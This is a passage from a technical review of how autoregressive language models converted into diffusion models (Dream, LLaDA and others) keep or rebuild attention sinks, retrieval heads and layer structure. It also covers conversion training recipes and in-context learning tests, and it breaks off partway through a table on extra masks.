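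This looks like clear evidence that conversion redirected the flow of information, but the calculation itself pulls causal models towards the first token. Suppose a causal model spreads its attention evenly and has no sink at all. Each layer then leaves half of the influence where it is and distributes the other half over all earlier positions and the current one, so the average distance from the first token shrinks by a quarter. Starting 999 positions away, the distance after 28 layers is

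$$999\times0.75^{28}\approx0.3.$$

In the standard version of the method, where each position's outgoing attention adds up to 1, nearly all influence would seem to come from the first token. The formula printed in the paper normalizes by incoming attention, which would weaken this effect. Dream's shift towards the relevant document is informative by itself, but the fixed peak in Qwen does not show that Qwen failed to use the document. Autoregressive models find specific information in long texts very well, even with a strong attention sink at the start.

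### Blocking a sink and adding one

If Dream still depended on its parent's sink, blocking the sink should do as much damage as in an autoregressive model. Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest 1, 5 or 10 sinks in every head. The accuracy on GSM8K was as follows:

| Sinks blocked | Dream-7B | LLaDA-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 85% |
| 1 | 79% | 75% | 2% |
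| 5 | 78% | 73% | 2% |
| 10 | 75% | 55% | 1% |

Blocking a single sink made Llama fail, while blocking ten lowered Dream's score by only seven points. On HumanEval, a test of short Python programs, Dream scored 60 percent normally and 57 percent with ten sinks blocked, a difference within the margin of error. Dream, the model with an autoregressive parent, depended on sinks the least of the three, the opposite of what one would expect if conversion had preserved this dependence.

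The procedure probably exaggerates the contrast. In the diffusion models, the team identified the sinks at one denoising step and blocked them at the next, so the block would have missed any sink that had moved. Llama's sink doesn't move, so the block always hit it. The team also selected Llama's sinks by a different rule, using only the last token's attention. Finally, Dream was converted from Qwen2.5-7B, not Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen2.5-7B may well fail in the same way, but without that measurement the result compares Dream with autoregressive models in general.

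Zhang and colleagues instead gave the model a permanent attention sink, one added token that attends only to itself and that every other token can see. They kept this token during both training and generation. They tested it in models converted from Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and in a 0.5B diffusion model trained from scratch.

| Model | HellaSwag without the token | HellaSwag with the token |
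|---|---|---|
| Converted, 0.5B | 35.2 | 48.9 |
| Converted, 1.5B | 59.5 | 61.3 |
| From scratch, 0.5B | 31.6 | 40.4 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. Scores on most of the other benchmarks also improved. One exception was the from-scratch model, which got worse on the harder of two science tests.

These results suggest that converted models benefit from a stable sink, whether or not it is the one their parent used. A token at the end of the text helped the converted 0.5B model about as much as one at the start, with HellaSwag scores of 48.2 and 48.9. Setting the token's value vector to zero made no difference. If the parent's heads had still needed a sink in first position, the token's position should have mattered. But the model could have learned where its new sink was during its 30 billion tokens of training, so the test cannot rule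 out that the heads needed a sink in first position at the beginning of conversion. The gain in the from-scratch model also shows that an unstable sink is a general problem of diffusion models rather than a sign of incomplete conversion.

A moving sink can distort the measurement of copying heads. The usual test for a retrieval head is based on which token receives the most attention from it. In the invented example above, the matching token therefore needs a higher logit than the sink's 6. If conversion raised the sink's logit to 8.1, the head would still give nearly half of its attention to the right token, but the sink would receive more, and the head would fail the test. A comparison of only the top tokens would then wrongly suggest that the head had stopped copying.

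### Retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues' retrieval score counts only heads that attend most to the exact needle token the model is producing. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to each generated token separately.

Dai and colleagues used a looser score, which counts how often the needle's tokens are among the $k$ tokens the head attends to most while the model writes its answer. Suppose the needle mentions Dolores Park and the model is about to produce "Park". A head that attends mainly to "Dolores" counts under this score but not under the stricter one. The looser score therefore also picks up heads that find the relevant passage without copying from it. These heads may well matter for answering the question, but a head with a high score is not necessarily a retrieval head as Wu and colleagues define it.

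The high-scoring heads were mostly in the middle and deep layers. Dai and colleagues take this as support for their view that shallow layers in diffusion models respond to the structure of the text and deeper layers to its content. They reached that view by splitting each attention logit into lengths and an angle,

$$q_i^\top k_j=\lVert q_i\rVert\,\lVert k_j\rVert\cos\theta_{ij}.$$

In the middle layers, the floating tokens had an advantage in both length and angle. Beyond about layer 20, their lengths were smaller than those of other tokens, so only the angle still favored them, and the other tokens' logits rose. This would leave more attention for tokens with useful content. The paper also links the pattern to the large gains that diffusion models make when a question comes with retrieved documents, though a heatmap of scores cannot establish that link.

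The heatmap provides little evidence about conversion because neither its caption nor the accompanying text identifies the model. If it shows LLaDA, then training from scratch also puts such heads in the middle and deep layers, and finding them there in Dream would not be evidence that Dream inherited them from Qwen2.5. If it shows Dream, there is no corresponding map of Qwen2.5 to compare it with. Depth is also a very coarse criterion. The upper half of Dream's network contains 392 of its 784 attention heads, so two models could have all their retrieval heads in that half without sharing any.

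Comparing individual heads would settle the matter much better. Dai and colleagues do not match the heads in Dream with those in Qwen2.5, and neither do Rulli and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues. This would require calculating a retrieval score for each of the 784 heads in both models and checking whether corresponding heads have similar scores. The result could then be compared with the correlations that Wu and colleagues found within and between model families.

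Such a comparison needs many trials, because Lin and colleagues found that the heads that copy change from one token to the next in autoregressive models, the only kind they studied. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 of 1,024 heads passed the test for copying at an average step, but 238 passed it at least once. The overlap between consecutive steps was only 0.28, so two sets of 13 heads would share about six. The overlap was 0.37 for Qwen3-8B, a later relative of Dream's parent, Qwen2.5. If Qwen2.5 were measured at one token and Dream at another, most of the active heads could differ even if conversion had changed nothing.

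Their ablations raise a related difficulty. When they switched off the heads active at each step, Llama-3.1-8B activated others, including an average of 4.5 to 7 of its 20 best retrieval heads overall. These substitutes did not fully compensate, and accuracy fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were off. A head that copies in Dream but is missing from Qwen2.5's usual list may therefore have already been a backup in Qwen2.5. Conversion would then have brought an existing head into regular use, which falls between inheriting a mechanism and rebuilding it.

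### Similarity between layers

Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, found the strongest resemblance between Dream and Qwen2.5. They measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden state. For the state $h_\ell^{(i)}$ of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, the similarity to the next layer is

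$$\mathrm{sim}\big(h_\ell^{(i)},h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}\big)=\frac{h_\ell^{(i)}\cdot h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}}{\lVert h_\ell^{(i)}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1}^{(i)}\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means the layer left the hidden state's direction unchanged. The measure ignores the state's length, which is useful because that length grows steeply in roughly the last third of the network. Averaging over tokens and prompts gives each model a profile from the first layer to the last.

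In LLaDA, the similarity stayed above 0.95 from layer 1 to layer 13, then declined, and was lowest in layers 24 to 31. Dream and Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. In both models, the similarity dropped in places between layers 2 and 6, and their profiles stayed close throughout the network. Goel and colleagues conclude that diffusion training did not erase the organization Dream inherited from Qwen2.5.

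Goel and colleagues also compared the hidden states of adjacent tokens within each layer. In LLaDA, these states had a similarity above 0.9 in the first 16 layers and became more distinct later. In Dream and Qwen2.5, they differed considerably at every depth. The researchers call this recency bias, meaning that the most recent tokens dominate each state, and consider it a remnant of left-to-right training.

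The measurement does not fully support the name. Neighbouring states can differ because each depends mostly on its own token, or because they draw on different distant parts of the text. Showing that recent tokens dominate would require changing tokens at various distances and measuring the effect on the state. Distinct states are useful for copying whatever the cause. An induction circuit has to mark each position with the token before it, and if all neighbouring states were alike, the model would have to store those marks in small differences.

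### Skipping layers

A layer that barely changes the hidden state may be dispensable. To test this, Goel and colleagues removed layers at inference time and passed the state directly to the next layer. For each model, they removed the layers whose input and output states were most similar, but never two adjacent layers. The figures here are averages over two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, as a percentage of each model's score with all layers in place.

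| Layers skipped | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 102% | 85% | 85% | 78% |
| 4 | 93% | 43% | 29% | 65% |
| 6 | 92% | 5% | 4% | 17% |

LLaDA lost little performance without six of its layers, while the instruction-tuned versions of Dream and Qwen2.5 both collapsed. Six layers are a slightly smaller share of LLaDA, which has 32, than of the other two models, which have 28. This hardly affects the comparison, because LLaDA still kept about 74 percent of its performance without eight layers, a quarter of the network.

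Goel and colleagues instead emphasize the comparison between Dream-Base and Qwen2.5-Instruct. Dream-Base tolerates the loss of four or six layers better, and they suggest that diffusion training partly reorganized the model. However, this comparison pairs a base model with an instruction-tuned one. When both models are instruction-tuned, Dream loses its advantage, and it does worse than Qwen with four layers removed. Instruction tuning could explain why both are fragile. Testing Qwen2.5-Base would show whether Dream-Base's tolerance comes from diffusion training.

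Small differences in these results mean little. For example, Dream-Base's score on MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, fell to 48 percent of its normal value with two layers missing but only to 91 percent with three missing. The contrast between LLaDA and the other two models is far too large to be noise of this kind.

LLaDA also uses the layers in its plateau. When the eight removed layers could include adjacent ones, its retention fell from 94 to 40 percent on GSM8K and from 60 to 8 percent on HumanEval. Its early layers seem able to compensate for a missing neighbour, but the model needs most of them. Small diffusion models trained from scratch have their previous-token and next-token heads in the first layer, and several LLaDA layers might contain similar heads. No one has checked whether this is why the model tolerates losing isolated layers.

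### What matching profiles leave open

Goel and colleagues compare each layer with the next one in the same model. They never compare a hidden state in Dream with the corresponding state in Qwen2.5, and the two could be completely different while the profiles agree. Take any rotation $Q$ and apply it to all of a model's hidden states. Since

$$(Qh_\ell)^\top(Qh_{\ell+1})=h_\ell^\top h_{\ell+1}$$

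and a rotation preserves length, every similarity in the profile remains the same. In two dimensions, a parent could go from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and its descendant from $(0,1)$ to $(-1,1)$. Both have a similarity of 0.71 between layers, but at each layer the parent's state is at a right angle to the descendant's.

Such a rotation is an extreme case, and Dream is unlikely to have undergone one. Its training started with the parent's weights, so at first the two models used the same directions for the same information. That also makes it feasible to compare them directly, by giving both models the same unmasked text and measuring the similarity of their states at the same layer and position. Two-way attention would cause some differences by itself, but a high similarity would be much better evidence of inheritance than two parallel curves.

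The profile is also insensitive to single heads. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the similarity is high whenever the addition is small compared with the stream. The similarity can be about 0.95 even when the addition is at right angles to the stream and a third as long, which is a lot of new information. Suppose a layer adds a vector 0.30 times as long as the stream, and one induction head in it adds a further 0.05 in another direction, with all three at right angles. The similarity is 0.957 with the head and 0.958 without it. Conversion could therefore remove every induction head in Dream and barely change the profile, as long as the rest of each layer stayed the same.

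Even a perfect match between the profiles of Dream and Qwen2.5 might not come from the weights Dream inherited, because the two models also share an architecture. LLaDA differs from both in architecture, tokenizer and training data, and it was trained on far less text than Qwen2.5. A model with less training may use its depth less fully, whatever its objective. Goel and colleagues note that they could not separate these factors because LLaDA was the only diffusion model of suitable size trained from scratch that was available to them.

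A diffusion model with Qwen2.5's architecture, trained from scratch, would show whether the plateau comes from the diffusion objective. An unrelated autoregressive model of the same size would show how specific the match is. If its profile were as close to Qwen2.5's as Dream's is, the resemblance would be a general one between autoregressive and converted models, and would not show which components a converted model keeps from its parent. For now, the skipping results are the stronger evidence because they show that Dream breaks down under the same treatment as Qwen2.5, though not necessarily for the same reason.

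### Feature dictionaries

Hidden states can also be compared by their content. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something recognizable, such as a topic or a particular string of letters. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on the same six layers of Dream-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same amount of training text.

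Each model has its own separately trained dictionaries, so a feature in one model has no fixed counterpart in another, but one can compare how well the dictionaries work. If a model continues from the rebuilt state instead of the original, its loss should rise a little, because the dictionary never captures everything. The loss did rise in Qwen2.5, but it fell in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA when the dictionary used few features at a time. By this measure, Dream's early layers resemble those of LLaDA, which was trained from scratch, although the similarity profiles suggest the reverse.

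This comparison is limited because the two models' losses measure different things. Dream's loss is for predicting masked tokens in partly masked text, while Qwen2.5's is for predicting the next token in unmasked text. Reconstructing a hidden state from a few features may remove noise from the masks. The effect could then come from the masked input, even if Dream still represented everything the way Qwen2.5 does.

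Steering experiments also gave mixed results. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction to the hidden states and scored how much more strongly its concept appeared in the text. At layers 1 to 14, the gains in Dream were within 0.05 of those in Qwen2.5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. At layer 27, the last layer, the gain was about 0.3 in Dream and 0.03 in Qwen2.5. Conversion may have mainly changed the end of the network, but both the agreement and the difference are hard to interpret because the features differed between the models and, in Dream, the team added the direction again at each of 30 denoising steps.

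Wang and colleagues inserted dictionaries trained on Dream-Base into the instruction-tuned version of Dream. At layers 1 to 23, these worked almost as well as dictionaries trained on the tuned model itself, but at layer 27 they raised the loss much more. This transfer test is the study's closest to a test of inheritance, but it measures what survives instruction tuning rather than conversion, because both models are diffusion models and the test does not insert Qwen2.5's dictionaries into Dream.

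Wang and colleagues already have the dictionaries for that experiment. The fairest version would use only unmasked tokens, because Qwen2.5 was not trained on mask tokens. If Qwen2.5's dictionary reconstructed Dream's states at layer 10 nearly as well as Dream's own dictionary does, the two models would have to share many directions at that layer, and Dream's states could not simply be a rotated copy of Qwen2.5's. A failure at layer 27 would be harder to attribute to diffusion, because ordinary instruction tuning alone made a dictionary fail at that depth.

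## Conversion training: what different recipes preserve

Some training experiments reuse the parent's hidden states or weight changes in the converted model, which gives a rougher test of whether the two models still share internal directions. If the converted model improves, much of what the parent learned must still be usable in it. This evidence is indirect, because a benchmark score can rise for reasons unrelated to copying heads.

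### Pulling hidden states towards the parent

REPR-ALIGN is the method in *Don't Retrain, Align* that pulls a converted model's hidden states towards those of its frozen parent. Its extra loss penalizes differences in direction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{denoise}}+\lambda\,\frac1K\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\frac1{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\Big(1-\cos\big(h^{D}_{\ell,i},\,h^{P}_{\ell,i}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h^{D}_{\ell,i}$ and $h^{P}_{\ell,i}$ are the states of the descendant and the parent at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, $K$ is the number of layers, and $I$ is the set of positions compared. The default weight $\lambda$ is 10.

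The team converted Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B with and without this loss, training each version for 200,000 steps on a 50-billion-token instruction dataset for code. Both versions start from the parent's weights, so the comparison measures what alignment adds to ordinary conversion. The main score is pass@10, the share of HumanEval problems that at least one of ten generated programs solves. Alignment raised it from 24.9% to 31.0% in the smaller model and from 31.1% to 40.5% in the larger one, and the paper reports that it cut training time by up to a factor of four. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the gains are about 10 and 15 more solved problems. They come from single runs without error bars.

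A 4B model trained with the same recipe scored 61.6 on pass@10, slightly above Dream-7B's 59.2. But Dream did far better on a single attempt, scoring 56.7 against the 4B model's 30.5. On MBPP, the 4B model's pass@10 was 37.0, no better than the 0.6B model's and well below Dream's 56.2. There is no unaligned 4B model to compare it with, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of alignment.

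*Don't Retrain, Align* interprets conversion as "relearning the decoding path rather than relearning language representations". Two further experiments seem to support this. One froze the embeddings, the output layer and all MLPs in the 1.7B model, training only attention and normalization. Training ran up to twice as fast, and pass@10 rose slightly. The other trained on a random subset of 0.8 billion tokens, which gave better scores than the full dataset after the same number of steps, although a full-length run would repeat that subset almost 100 times.

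### Preservation or regularization?

Alignment could also have produced these results simply by acting as a good regularizer, keeping aggressive training from damaging the model. The peak learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$, thirty times the $10^{-5}$ that Fu and colleagues and *From Next-Token to Next-Block* use for their conversions. Ye and colleagues had found that too high a rate quickly degrades what a model inherits. The unaligned baseline may therefore have lost knowledge that a lower rate would have preserved. If so, alignment did preserve the parent's representations, but ordinary conversion need not destroy them. Small models often tolerate higher rates, though, so only a baseline with a tuned learning rate could settle this.

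Alignment also helps the descendant learn to denoise. The frozen parent receives as input the token that the descendant has to predict, so the parent's state at the masked position encodes that token. Matching this state is a richer training target than predicting the token alone, and it could speed up learning even if nothing from the parent needed to be preserved.

The paper's main text describes a loss that compares all positions, but its appendix restricts the comparison to masked positions. If the appendix is right and "masked positions" means the blanks themselves, the loss never acts directly on the prompt's visible tokens. It would then not directly protect against the false match at those tokens, where an induction head attends to the blank instead of the source.

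The choice of weight and layers matters a good deal. These figures appear to come from the 0.6B model, whose unaligned pass@10 was 24.9:

| Alignment | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| All layers, weight 1 | 7.5 | 22.6 |
| All layers, weight 5 | 9.9 | 26.8 |
| All layers, weight 10 | 18.0 | 31.0 |
| All layers, weight 20 | 11.3 | 29.3 |
| Lower third only | 11.3 | 25.0 |
| Middle third only | 15.7 | 31.1 |
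| Upper third only | 9.0 | 31.7 |

Weak alignment did not help, and very strong alignment helped less than the default, so the converted model apparently has to differ somewhat from the original. Aligning only the lower third of the layers gave the same pass@10 as no alignment. These layers may change little during conversion, leaving alignment nothing to preserve, or they may need to change, for instance to form the next-token heads that small diffusion models develop in their first layer.

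Rotating all of the parent's states with a fixed matrix before comparing them could separate preservation from the other explanations. The rotated states contain the same information in different coordinates. If they helped just as much as the original states, the gain would come from the richer target. If they hurt while the original states helped, the gain would come from coordinates the descendant already shares with its parent.

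Alignment does little to protect copying heads. Suppose an induction head adds a vector one-twentieth as long as the rest of the state and at right angles to it. Losing the head lowers the cosine similarity by only 0.00125, which adds about 0.0125 to the total loss at an alignment weight of 10. If the same head raises the probability of a repeated token from 0.1 to 0.9, losing it adds 2.2 to the denoising loss at that blank. The main incentive to keep such a head therefore comes from the denoising loss, even with alignment.

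The freezing experiment shows more about which parts of the model conversion needs to change. With the MLPs fixed, the model could still learn to denoise by changing attention and normalization, so the parent's MLPs must have remained useful. The experiment also froze the mask symbol's embedding, so training could not fix false matches in the simplest way, by changing that embedding, and the attention layers would have had to fix them instead. But every run in this experiment and on the small subset used alignment, so these results do not show that an unaligned model could be converted the same way.

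### Adding the parent's later training to the descendant

Qin and colleagues reused weights instead of hidden states. Let $A_b$ be an autoregressive base model, $A_p$ the same model after further training such as instruction tuning, and $D_b$ the diffusion model converted from $A_b$. Their method, A2D, adds the difference directly:

$$D_{\text{new}}=D_b+\alpha\,(A_p-A_b)$$

For each pair of models, the scale $\alpha$ was chosen on one benchmark and kept for all the others. The table gives results on those other benchmarks.

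| Parent and descendant | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Dream-7B | GSM8K | 66.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Dream-Coder | BigCodeBench (programming) | 25.2 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, DiffuCoder | BigCodeBench (programming) | 33.9 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DreamReasoner-8B | AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 5.8 | 21.2 |
| Ministral-3-3B, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-3B | GSM8K | 59.1 | 88.1 |
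| Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma | SLAKE (medical images) | 63.2 | 67.3 |

Part of these gains may come from handling prompts better. The Nemotron base model scored 59.1 on GSM8K with a plain prompt but 78.0 with the instruction format that the modified model received. The modified model improves on the first score by 29 points and on the second by 10. On HumanEval, however, the instruction format lowered the base model's score, so a better prompt alone does not explain the gains.

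Simple addition works, which strongly suggests that the models share weight coordinates. An update to a weight matrix is a sum of terms of the form $ba^\top$, each of which adds $b$ to the output in proportion to the input's component along $a$. A term learned in Qwen2.5 helps Dream only if $a$ still represents roughly the same thing and later layers still use $b$ in roughly the same way.

Conversion also changed the weights substantially. The difference between Dream's weights and Qwen2.5's has a length of 729, about 32 times the length of Qwen2.5's instruction-tuning update (23). The update still worked on the converted weights, so the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to whether their components remain compatible.

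In an ablation on MATH-500, the full update raised Dream's score from 20.8 to 40.8. Leaving out the attention weights made no difference, but leaving out the MLP weights reduced the score to 30.4. This is still well above the original score, so the remaining weights, mostly attention, have some effect of their own. The evidence for shared coordinates is therefore good for the MLPs and weaker for attention heads. There is hardly any for induction heads, because learning to answer math questions need not change how a model copies.

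### Where addition fails

DiffuCoder is the most puzzling failure. It has the same parent as Dream-Coder, received the same update, and is about as far from that parent (627, against 589 for Dream-Coder). Yet even with $\alpha=0.1$, two of its three programming scores fell. With $\alpha=0.4$, its score on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, dropped from 61.6 to 47.6. Two conversions of the same parent can apparently differ in how much of the parent remains usable, although Qin and colleagues evaluated them with different settings.

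Larger updates did not transfer to Dream. Qwen2.5-Math comes from Qwen2.5 by continued pretraining, so adding the full difference between their weights to Qwen2.5 gives Qwen2.5-Math exactly. Adding the same difference to Dream reduced its GSM8K score from 76.6 to zero, and adding even 5 percent of it lowered the score to 74.8. The difference has a length of 1,877, more than twice that of the conversion. The shared coordinates seem to hold for small updates but not for one this large.

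Addition also works less well in the opposite direction on GSM8K, though not on every test. When Qin and colleagues added Dream's own instruction-tuning update to Qwen2.5, GSM8K fell from 62.5 to 56.0. They suggest that the update depends on things Dream acquired during conversion, which would fit Dream keeping many of Qwen2.5's mechanisms and adding some of its own. The same addition raised Qwen2.5's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 40.5 to 46.7.

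In diffusion models with their own instruction tuning, replacing part of the diffusion update with the autoregressive one raised the average over seven pairs from 72.3 to 76.8. Shrinking the diffusion update without adding the autoregressive one raised it to 74.2, so a good part of the gain does not require the autoregressive parent. The merged Dream followed almost the same generation order as before, so the autoregressive update probably did not help by turning Dream back into a left-to-right model.

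### How attention patterns affect conversion

Dream switched to full two-way attention, and many later recipes change the parent's attention less. The experiments in which Fu and colleagues tested the output shift also compared several attention patterns. In the block-wise versions, a token can attend to its own block and earlier ones, but not to later ones. The scores are averages over the same six tests:

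| Model or attention pattern | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original autoregressive model | 41.8 |
| Full two-way attention | 19.3 |
| Block-wise, earlier blocks partly masked | 28.2 |
| Block-wise, earlier blocks clean | 38.4 |

Doubling the training of the version with masks in earlier blocks did not help. Its average was 27.7.

Fu and colleagues also plotted how much the weights changed. Full two-way attention changed both the attention and MLP layers more than block-wise attention with clean earlier blocks did. Leaving masks in the earlier blocks increased the change in the MLPs, and larger blocks generally did too. They conclude that block-wise attention works better because it preserves more of the parent model.

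The plots fit this explanation, but about half of the improvement comes from cleaner context, with the order of attention between blocks unchanged. Clean context also matches what the model sees during generation, which could raise scores without preserving any circuit. Very small blocks changed the weights least but scored worse than moderate ones, so smaller weight changes are not always better. The best block size was 16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 64 for Qwen3-4B.

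The lengths that Qin and colleagues measured are consistent with these plots. DreamReasoner, which generates text in blocks, is at a distance of 459 from its parent, compared with 729 for Dream. The comparison is rough because these are absolute lengths for different parents and training runs.

*From Next-Token to Next-Block* keeps attention strictly causal in all finished text and allows two-way attention only in the block the model is currently filling. After 2,000 training iterations, this context-causal version beat ordinary block-wise attention 68.8 to 60.1 on GSM8K and 41.5 to 24.4 on HumanEval.

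The method also keeps a next-token loss on a clean copy of each text and doubles the block size step by step from 1 to 32. For openPangu-7B, plain training on the final attention pattern averaged 49.0 over four tests. The next-token loss raised the average to 53.0, and gradual block growth raised it to 54.9. Opening connections at random, as in mask annealing, reached only 44.3. Results on individual tests varied more. In Qwen3-8B, the full method raised the average from 50.9 to 53.3, but HumanEval fell from 42.7 to 31.7.

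Conversion is also possible without any two-way attention. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *From AR to Diffusion*, present a method called FLUID that keeps openPangu-7B causal throughout and trains it to fill up to 16 masks at the end of the text. A small added network decides how many masks to use each time. Their ablation compares causal with two-way attention:

| Attention | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
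|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 91.9 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Two-way | 82.5 | 53.6 | 42.8 |

Ma and colleagues trained on only 2.7 billion tokens, all from answers the parent model had generated. They also restricted each weight change to a low-rank matrix and kept a next-token loss. These choices make it easy for the converted model to stay close to its parent. Two-way attention is a larger change and may need more training than this setup allows. The ablation measures how little training it takes to learn each pattern, so it doesn't show what would survive a conversion as long as Dream's.

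### Predictions for induction and retrieval heads

The experiments above measured scores and weight changes, not individual heads. The claims below are predictions based on which tokens a head can attend to under each pattern.

| Attention pattern | Induction circuit | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Full two-way | Any blank can draw attention away from the source, and next-token heads can form anywhere | The states of the relevant passage can change at every denoising step |
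| Block-wise | Interference from blanks stays within the current block, and next-token heads can form inside blocks | Finished passages stay fixed, although each token also sees the rest of its block |
| Context-causal | The source gets its labels as in the parent, and only queries in the current block have to change | Finished passages are read as in the parent |
| Strictly causal | The parent's circuit can fill the first blank, and next-token heads cannot form | Finished passages are read as in the parent |

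If this is right, retrieval heads are most likely to be inherited under the last two patterns. A retrieval head finds a passage by its keys and copies from its values. When the passage is still processed causally, there is little need for conversion to change either. Under full two-way attention, later text and masks can alter both, so the head may have to adapt even if it keeps its function.

Context-causal attention should also produce an unusual circuit for copying when the clue is to the right of the blank. Suppose the text contains the sequence A B C and a separate blank followed by C, which the model should fill with B. In the small diffusion models of Catruna and Radoi, a next-token head labels the B in the sequence as coming before C. Under context-causal attention, B cannot attend to C, so no head can write this label in finished text. But the parent's previous-token head already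 labels the C in the sequence as coming after B. A new head could attend from the blank to that C and copy B from its label, instead of copying the token C itself. The usual test for induction heads would miss this head because the head attends to the token after the one being copied.

The choice of training data within a pattern also matters. Fu and colleagues place more of the masks towards the end of each block as less of the text is masked. Fewer blanks then have only their right neighbour visible, which weakens the incentive to develop next-token heads. The next-token loss in the context-causal and strictly causal recipes directly rewards the parent's induction circuit whenever a text repeats itself. This loss is probably the strongest incentive in any of these recipes to keep that circuit.

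When a strictly causal model fills several consecutive blanks at once, only the first comes right after a visible token. FLUID always accepts its first prediction but accepts later ones only if the model is confident enough. Copying a long unfamiliar string should therefore stay accurate but slow down to a few tokens per step, unless the model has learned to use tokens further back.

Retrieval over long distances also depends on the length of the training texts. Ma and colleagues trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, and *Don't Retrain, Align* on up to 4,096. These sequences are too short for the training loss to penalize a change that breaks copying from 20,000 tokens away. *From Next-Token to Next-Block* trained its final 7B model on sequences of 8,000 and then 32,000 tokens, which rewards retrieval heads that still work at those distances.

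LLaDA2.0 combines several of these conditions in one model, because its blocks grew to the full sequence and then shrank again. The early phase should favour the parent's circuits, while the long middle phase exposes them to full two-way attention. The return to small blocks could then bring the parent's heads back into use or leave the model with heads formed during the middle phase. Measuring the same heads at the end of each phase would distinguish these outcomes while keeping the parent and architecture constant.

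## Behaviour: copying, retrieval and few-shot learning after conversion

One can also test a converted model's behaviour, using prompts that contain information needed for the answer. If Dream fails at a task that Qwen2.5 can do, conversion may have destroyed the mechanism behind it, or the mechanism may remain but something prevents the model from using it. If Dream succeeds, it may have inherited the mechanism or rebuilt it.

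A converted model may rebuild its in-context learning rather than inherit it, because diffusion models such as LLaDA can learn to use their prompts without starting from an autoregressive model. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to expect this. In its simplified setting, where the prompt is a set of solved examples, an autoregressive model learns by predicting each example from the earlier ones, while a masked model predicts each from all the others. The bounds on the final error depend on the number of training tasks and examples in essentially the same way for both. Experiments on synthetic functions also found in-context learning in masked models, but did not cover natural language.

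Failures can also be misleading. Dream scored 77.2 on GSM8K in Ye and colleagues' tests but only 3.9 in Jeon and Ham's, where the model filled 512 positions in 128 steps, about four at a time, in random order. The gap probably comes mostly from this generation method, since a model that can't do arithmetic could not have scored 77.2.

### Learning a rule from examples

The first reports on converted models were favourable. In 2024 Gong and colleagues described DiffuGPT and DiffuLLaMA as competitive with their autoregressive counterparts and able to learn from examples in the prompt. *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models*, a 2025 survey, went further and rated their in-context learning on par with that of autoregressive models. These models are now old, and ordinary benchmarks measure this ability only roughly, because a model can answer a question such as the capital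 of Peru from its training without learning anything from the solved examples in the prompt.

*Masks Can Be Distracting* (Piskorz, Pinneri et al., 2026) compares Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B on new tasks that avoid this problem. Each question lists a few words, such as "knit", "quirky" and "persuade", and the model has to choose one. Only the solved examples show whether the rule is to pick the adjective, the verb or the fruit. The prompt contains ten relevant examples and 40 distractors that follow a different rule, such as picking the largest number. Combining eight word rules with two number rules gives 16 tasks of 1,000 questions each. Every answer is a single token, so the order in which a diffusion model fills its blanks cannot affect the result.

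In the first experiment, the team kept the question at the end of the prompt and moved the ten relevant examples through it as a block. Dream and LLaDA were both most accurate when the examples came right before the question, and their accuracy fell steadily as the examples moved away. Earlier studies of autoregressive models often found a U-shaped curve instead, with good results for information at either end of the prompt. Researchers have attributed the advantage of the beginning mainly to causal attention, so it makes sense that Dream lacks this advantage, and that fits the finding that Dream no longer has its family's strong attention sink on the first token.

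The team then moved the question too. Accuracy was highest when the relevant examples were close to the masked answer, wherever the answer was in the prompt, so the bias is towards nearby text rather than the end of the prompt. Dream generally did better when the examples were to the left of the masked answer, and Piskorz and colleagues compare this to the behaviour of the autoregressive models Dream came from.

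A second task, classifying points with three coordinates, gave a similar result. Dream relied more on nearby examples when the question was at the right end of the prompt than when it was at the left.

A preference for the left is expected if Dream still uses heads from Qwen2.5, which could attend only in that direction. But it is weak evidence that Dream still uses any particular head. New heads could develop the same preference if they build on representations that Qwen2.5 formed from left to right, and Dream's output shift already makes the two sides of a blank unequal.

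The preference for nearby text is even weaker evidence of inheritance, because LLaDA has it too. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from the training loss, which gives each masked token more weight when few tokens are masked and its neighbours are usually enough to predict it. Dream's weighting favours such tokens even more. However, the position of the examples hardly affected the base version of LLaDA-MoE, a mixture-of-experts relative of LLaDA, although its accuracy was lower overall. Its training on longer texts may explain why position mattered so little. The masked loss therefore does not seem to make the bias unavoidable.

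### Extra masks

Users seldom know an answer's length in advance, so the row of masks after the prompt is usually longer than the answer. To measure how much the extra masks hurt performance, Piskorz and colleagues appended different numbers of masks, had the model predict them all in one step, and scored only the first, which held the answer. As a control, they appended a string of dots instead of the extra masks.

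| Model | Drop in accuracy with extra masks | Drop with extra dots |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B-Base | 6 points, at about 20 masks | Similar |
| Dream-7B-Instruct | 8 points, at about 20 masks | Similar |
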